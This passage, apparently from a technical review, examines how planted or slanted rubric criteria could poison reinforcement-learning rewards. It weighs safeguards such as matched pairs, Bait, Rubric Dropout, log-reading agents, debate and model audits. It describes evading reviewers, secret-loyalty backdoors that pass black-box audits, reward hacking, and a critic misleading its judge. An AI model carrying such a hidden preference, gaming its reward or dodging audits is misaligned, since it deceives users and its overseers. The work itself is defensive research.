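The one-in-five figure is an assumption, but there is reason to doubt that reviewers would do much better outside their own field. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that non-experts who applied 367 criteria from a benchmark of professional work in finance, consulting and physics matched the experts' verdicts only 64% of the time. Deciding whether a criterion belongs in a rubric is presumably harder than deciding whether a response meets it.

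Finding one odd criterion may not be enough, because it looks like one contractor's quirk. At least two of the same kind are needed to suggest a pattern. In a sample of 200, a reader who recognizes every such criterion has a 26% chance of finding two or more, while a reader who recognizes one in five has less than a 2% chance.

Reviewers have better odds if they know which subject to check. ARES contains 13,974 rubrics on medicine and health. If all 509 tainted rubrics were among them, a reviewer who read 200 medical rubrics and could recognize one in five tainted ones would have a 77% chance of finding at least one. A dishonest contractor who works on a single subject is therefore easier to catch than one who spreads the same number of criteria over the whole set. But the narrow attack is also more likely to work, because a policy can learn to behave differently on one subject. Yue and Vance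 made a model refuse most questions about former capitals by changing only 12 of 750 verdicts, or 1.6%.

Training uses every rubric, whether or not anyone has read it. Li and colleagues made three passes through their data, so with eight attempts at each prompt, 509 tainted rubrics would help score about 12,000 responses.

### Criteria that anyone would approve

A reviewer who examines a planted criterion may find nothing wrong with it. Many of the medical criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues classified reward a safety disclaimer, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action, and hardly anyone would remove one from a rubric. Over the training run, the share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category. The researchers suggest that a model can meet these criteria by attaching stock warnings. Someone who wanted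 to make the model more cautious than its developer intended could have tried adding such criteria to a few thousand more rubrics, and each would have had a good medical justification.

A set of rubrics can also be slanted even if no single rubric is. For example, the rubrics for questions about one company's drug might require the response to list its side effects, while those for a competitor's drug do not. Every criterion is accurate and in the patient's interest, but a policy trained on them could learn to make the first drug sound more dangerous than the second. A reviewer who reads the rubrics one at a time, as people normally do, would not see this. The reviewer would have to think of counting which criteria appear with each drug, because the slant would show up only in that count.

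Readers also cannot tell from a rubric's text what its writer intended. The same sentence favoring one treatment could come from a specialist who sincerely prefers it, a specialist paid by its maker, or a language model that learned the preference from its training data. Passing a benchmark does not rule out a problem either, since Ding and colleagues studied rubric edits that passed and still shifted the judge's preferences.

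Looking for tainted rubrics also produces false alarms. Suppose that one rubric in 200 is tainted, and that the reader who recognizes one tainted rubric in five also flags 2% of the honest ones as odd. Among 200 rubrics, the reader would flag about four honest ones and, on average, 0.2 tainted ones, so only about one flagged rubric in twenty would be tainted. A vendor that treated each flag as an accusation would mostly accuse honest experts, and reviewers would soon learn to give unusual criteria the benefit of the doubt.

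### How program code compares

Reading program code is not a reliable way to find sabotage either. The malicious versions of LiteLLM reached users through an ordinary package update, and a skilled programmer can hide a harmful instruction in a few characters that look like a mistake. In some respects prose is easier to audit. A physician can read a medical rubric without knowing how to program, and far more people can judge a sentence about sodium bicarbonate than can judge the software around it. A criterion is also short and mostly self-contained, so a reviewer can delete a doubtful one without breaking the rest. Under a weighted sum, a planted criterion of weight 1 in a rubric worth 20 can add at most 0.05 to the reward, whereas one line of code can override everything else in the program. A reviewer can also search a million criteria for a company's name in seconds.

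A criterion written in prose has no fixed meaning. A code reviewer who is unsure about a line can work out its effect from the rules of the programming language, but no such rules exist for a criterion. Its effect depends on the judge model, so replacing the judge, or accepting a supplier's update to it, can change what every criterion rewards even if the rubric's wording stays the same.

Developers can move some criteria from prose into code. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides rubrics into criteria that a program can check against known targets and "fuzzy" ones that require understanding language. Most of the criteria that matter in open-ended tasks may be fuzzy. Han and Kim gave a model 75 criteria and four simple programs that checked for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting errors and overlap with a source text. The model assigned none of the criteria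 to a program, though a larger collection of programs would surely have covered some.

Someone who distrusts a rubric can test it as a programmer tests code, by running it on chosen inputs. They give the judge pairs of responses that differ in one respect and see which scores higher. This tests the rubric, the judge prompt and the judge together.

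## Tests and safeguards for rubrics and judges

A developer can use matched pairs of answers to check a grader for bias toward one drug maker before training starts. The developer takes a good answer, makes a copy that replaces the drug with a rival's equivalent, and has the judge score both. If the criteria are unbiased, the two scores should be similar.

A planted criterion of weight 1 in a rubric with a total weight of 20 moves the score by 0.05. If the judge's inconsistency makes the difference within a pair vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, sixteen pairs are enough to detect the bias at two standard errors, provided that every rubric contains the criterion. If only 1% of rubrics contain it, the average difference falls to 0.0005, and the same test needs 160,000 pairs.

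Comparing the verdicts criterion by criterion takes less work. Swapping the company's name should change the verdict on the planted criterion and on few others, so the developer can read only the criteria whose verdicts changed. For 20,000 rubrics, this takes 40,000 gradings, about as many as ten training steps with 512 prompts and eight responses each. This method doesn't work with a judge that returns a single overall rating.

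Matched pairs, like OpenAI's search for "goblin", can only confirm a bias that someone already suspects. Testing each additional company or subject requires another 40,000 gradings, and a backdoored judge would pass unless the pairs included its trigger. No published experiment appears to have tested whether matched pairs can detect a deliberately planted criterion.

### Repairing a rubric before training

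Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for rubrics that a bad answer can satisfy. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model plays several roles. As the attacker, it writes a complete answer meant to meet every criterion but still fail the task, and it names the fault. A separate judge then grades the answer against the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge decides whether the fault is real and serious, without seeing the criteria or the score.

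A repair agent then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses marks and a review agent approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row pass without an accepted change.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of response pairs with known preferences. The rubrics scored the better response higher in 77.1% of cases on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an answer, the figure fell to 71.7%. The researchers also trained three small policies on 2,000 real user questions and evaluated each on five measures. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

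These tests concern accidental gaps, but the method should also catch a deliberate deletion. If someone removed the line about overcorrection from the bicarbonate rubric, an answer with the right dose but no warning would get full marks, which is the kind of fault the attacker looks for.

An added criterion is harder to catch. If the rubric rewards naming one company's product, the attacker's answer must name it to pass, and the quality judge would flag the answer only if it rated the mention a substantial failure. The repair agent has instructions to make small changes and preserve valid criteria, so the planted criterion would probably survive. RubricArmor also gives someone trying to plant a behavior another place to interfere, because a bias in the model that plays all these roles could affect every rubric it repairs.

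Each rubric needs repeated model calls, but the developer runs this process only once, before training. The total number of calls grows quickly over the first three rounds and then levels off, because more than half of the rubrics stop changing early.

### Testing a reward with bait

In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard against someone who corrupts the reward on purpose. They showed that an attack could cost as little as $20 on Tinker, a service that trains a model with the customer's own reward function. When they trained GPT-OSS-20B with a reward that favored harmful answers, its average harm score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.25 to 79.2.

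Their defense requires a model that the provider has trained in advance to give harmful answers. During training, the provider secretly replaces six of the 24 responses in a group with this model's answers and sends the whole group to the customer's reward function. The provider then calculates

reward divergence = average reward of the bait answers − average reward of the other answers.

If the result is zero or higher, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so that training discourages what the customer's reward favored. The provider leaves the bait answers out of the update.

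In the main experiment, a fifth of the prompts were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model's harm score was 28.6 without the defense and 6.8 with it, about the same as before training. The defense did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary task. It worked less well with two other ordinary tasks, where it lowered the harm score from 59.4 to 14.5 and from 61.1 to 22.0.

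Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that the harmful reward had scored. Early in training, it wrongly flagged up to 75% of ordinary groups. Most of these errors did no harm, because the policy's answers had all scored zero and reversing a score of zero changes nothing. With Bait, training took 3.8% longer and needed 46.7% more GPU memory, mainly to keep the bait model running.

The researchers then tested the defense against an attacker who knows about it. This attacker guesses that the most harmful answers are bait and sets their rewards to zero. With the best setting, Bait missed about 30% of the harmful groups. However, the attacker also zeroed the rewards for some of the policy's own harmful answers, which undermined the harmful training, and the model became no more harmful than before. The attacker did better when the provider used only one bait answer per group, and the harm score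 rose to 13.7.

This is stronger evidence than most safeguards have, because the attacker was deliberate and could adapt. But the reward was openly harmful, and a subtle preference could escape the same test. Suppose a planted criterion adds 0.05 for naming a company, and the bait answers that name it otherwise score 0.20 lower than the policy's own answers. The divergence is −0.15, so Bait does not flag it. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the two answers in each pair are equally good. Probing during training, however, could reveal a change that a supplier makes to a hosted judge after the run has begun.

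### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step, keeping at least three. It uses the same remaining criteria for all responses to a prompt, because GRPO compares those responses with one another. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

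The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another developer, graded the policy on outside test questions. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

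| Model size | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped.

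All of this hacking was accidental, and the method's mathematics suggests that it would do little against a planted criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies its average contribution to the differences between responses by 1 − f. The factor is the same for every criterion, so a planted one keeps its relative weight. If half of the criteria drop out of a rubric with a total weight of 20, a planted criterion of weight 1 has no share of the score half the time and a share of about 0.1 the other half, so its average share is still about 0.05.

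Their result applies before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and that division could make dropout help the planter. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four meet an honest criterion worth 5 points, one shows the planted trait, worth 1 point, and all eight get the same verdicts on everything else. With the full rubric, the trait gives its attempt a lead of about 0.4 standard deviations over an equally good one. If each of these two criteria independently drops out half the time, the planted one is the only difference left in a quarter of cases, and the lead in those cases is 3.0 standard deviations. The average lead over all cases is about 0.86, more than twice the lead without dropout. No experiment appears to have tested this, and the effect would be smaller in groups that differ on many honest criteria.

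The researchers also tested Block Dropout, which drops similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear together in one case out of eight, compared with half of the cases when they are dropped as a block. Block Dropout improved on ordinary dropout for both subjects and all three model sizes. It would also stop a planter from keeping a preference in nearly every step by repeating it in different words, although the preference would still have its full relative weight on average.

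### Reading the training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for a habit once it has begun to form. The agent receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards from a CHERRL run, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what has changed, writes small programs to count it, and looks for the step where the count began to rise.

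The agent raised an alarm in all six runs that produced a habit. In five of them, its best version placed the onset within 16 steps of the researchers' estimate. In the sixth, where the habit was a fixed format that spread slowly, it was 82 steps late. The agent could also describe a habit, as when it reported that the policy was repeating "empower" in one of the runs that rewarded certain words.

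General coding agents also found all six habits but dated their onset less accurately. One that used Claude Haiku placed the start of self-praise at step 158 instead of 460. A simpler monitor, which examined a few responses from each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed three of the six habits. A single polite closing phrase looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when the phrase becomes common over time.

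The researchers deliberately chose these biases, but gave them large bonuses and did not try to hide them. A preference that affects only questions about one disease would leave less evidence. If 1% of prompts concern that disease, a step with 512 prompts contains only about five such prompts. All six test runs also contained a habit, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

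The agent worked on logs of completed runs. A developer could instead run it during training and return to an earlier checkpoint if it raised an alarm. Because it examines the policy's outputs, it could in principle detect a habit caused by any part of the grader, though someone would still have to find the cause.

### Adding a critic

A judge might make fewer mistakes if another model pointed out the faults in each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve problems and to criticize solutions, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as the judge. The judge read the critique of each solution and then voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

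The rewards did not use the known answers, so the researchers could check the judge against them. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less reliable during training, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and was more stable afterward. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%. The critic's effect on stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

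The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each training batch for the critic, which slowed the solver's progress. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections, and reward hacking got worse.

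The judge in these experiments was weak but had no hidden preference, and every problem had a correct answer. If the judge had a planted criterion, debate could help enforce it, because the critic is rewarded for anything that lowers the solver's score. For example, if the judge prompt favors answers that name a certain company, the critic would earn reward by criticizing solutions that leave the company out.

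### Auditing the finished model

If a habit survives training, an audit might still find it before release. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

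The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the beginning of the model's reply. None worked when the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or even when they knew which situations activated it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts and most of the others in far fewer.

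An automated auditor called Petri did no better until it was given the politician and the situation. It then drew out the behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations even without the secret training, so a raw count could mislead an auditor. Comparing politicians was more informative. Given the same information, the five simpler techniques drew out the behavior in 18% of attempts for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

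An auditor without a suspect could repeat such comparisons for every plausible beneficiary and situation, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Testing 100 beneficiaries in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These counts are tiny, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. A planted criterion leaves no such conversations in a dataset, because it works through the scores of the policy's own responses. The closest things to check are the rubrics and the training log, where the signs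 would be much less obvious.

A 2025 audit at Anthropic comes closer to a search for a planted criterion, because the model under examination had learned to exploit biases in reward models. Marks and colleagues had some teams train models with hidden objectives and other teams try to find those objectives. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions, but tools that examine the model's internal activity could recover the hidden objective. These tools used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that separate this activity into simpler features.

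Developers can use such tools on their own models, but outside auditors often cannot. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing every checkpoint, including its internals, but warn that thorough audits of the largest models take a lot of computing power. Nobody seems to have audited a model whose hidden preference came from a planted rubric criterion. Such a preference might leave different traces from one learned from examples.

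### Records, reviewers and independent checks

Organizational measures can make it harder to plant a criterion and easier to find out who did it. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend using storage that prevents silent edits, requiring more than one person to approve changes, logging every change, and recording which model generated each item. They give no test results and do not discuss rubrics, but the same measures would suit rubrics and judge prompts.

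A useful record would name each criterion's author, or the model and prompt that drafted it, as well as its reviewer and the judge that applied it. It should also include rejected drafts and the examples used in revisions, because the final rubric in the attack by Ding and colleagues contained no evidence of intent.

Requiring a separate reviewer prevents a dishonest author from approving their own work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters with known malicious samples. A developer could similarly measure how often reviewers recognize slanted criteria by adding, say, 50 of them to the review queue and removing them before training. If reviewers flagged ten, their estimated detection rate would be 20%, with a standard error of about six percentage points.

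These measures slow people down, and Banerjee and Aarne expect the lost productivity to discourage companies from adopting many of them. They also note that keeping teams from seeing each other's work can lower its quality and give unusual power to the few people who know the whole process.

A judge from a different model family helps mainly when the bias is in the first judge's parameters, as in Kim and Choi's subliminal transfer. Merging two judges also targets bias in the parameters, and it worked against the trigger that Tong and colleagues planted. Experiments by Ding and colleagues showed that a different judge or a majority vote offers less protection against slanted text.

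Price also limits how often a developer can use a second judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang, Guo and colleagues about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it for periodic checks rather than for every reward. Those checks still revealed a decline that the cheaper judge's scores did not show.

The questions for these checks also came from outside the training set, and physicians had written the medical rubrics. Such validation data works best if the people who write the training rubrics have never seen it, because they could otherwise try different wordings until one passed. A second benchmark reduced the drift in only some of Ding and colleagues' settings, and it would miss a habit that leaves general quality intact, as happened in two of the CHERRL medical models. The hidden validation data would need to include matched pairs for the preferences a planter is most likely to want in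 order to catch that kind of habit.

In the table, a safeguard is "tested" if an experiment measured it against a deliberately introduced bias, "argued" if only reasoning or evidence from other kinds of failure supports it, and "untested" if it has none of this support.

| Safeguard | Rubric text | Judge prompt | Judge parameters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Argued | Argued | Argued, except for hidden triggers | Two gradings per rubric for each suspected bias |
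| RubricArmor | Argued for deleted criteria, untested for added ones | Untested | Untested | Repeated model calls for each rubric, before training |
| Bait | Argued | Tested, for openly harmful rewards | Argued | 3.8% more time, 46.7% more GPU memory |
| Rubric Dropout | Untested, and theory suggests little benefit | Untested | Untested | No extra judge calls |
| Log-reading agent | Argued | Tested, for large biases that nobody hid | Argued | Model calls to analyze the log |
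| Debate | Untested | Untested | Argued, for weak judges without a hidden preference | Slower training, limits on critiques |
| Audit by conversation | Untested | Untested | Untested | 20 conversations or more per suspected combination |
| Audit of the model's internals | Argued | Argued | Argued | Access to the parameters, heavy computing |
| Version history and separate reviewers | Argued | Argued | Argued, for swapped files only | Slower work |
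| Judge from another family | Argued | Tested, with little benefit | Tested, for subliminal transfer | A second judge, possibly at 20 times the price |
| Merging two judges | Untested | Untested | Tested, for a trigger word | A second judge with the same base model |
| Unseen validation data | Argued | Tested, with partial benefit | Argued | New questions and expert labels |
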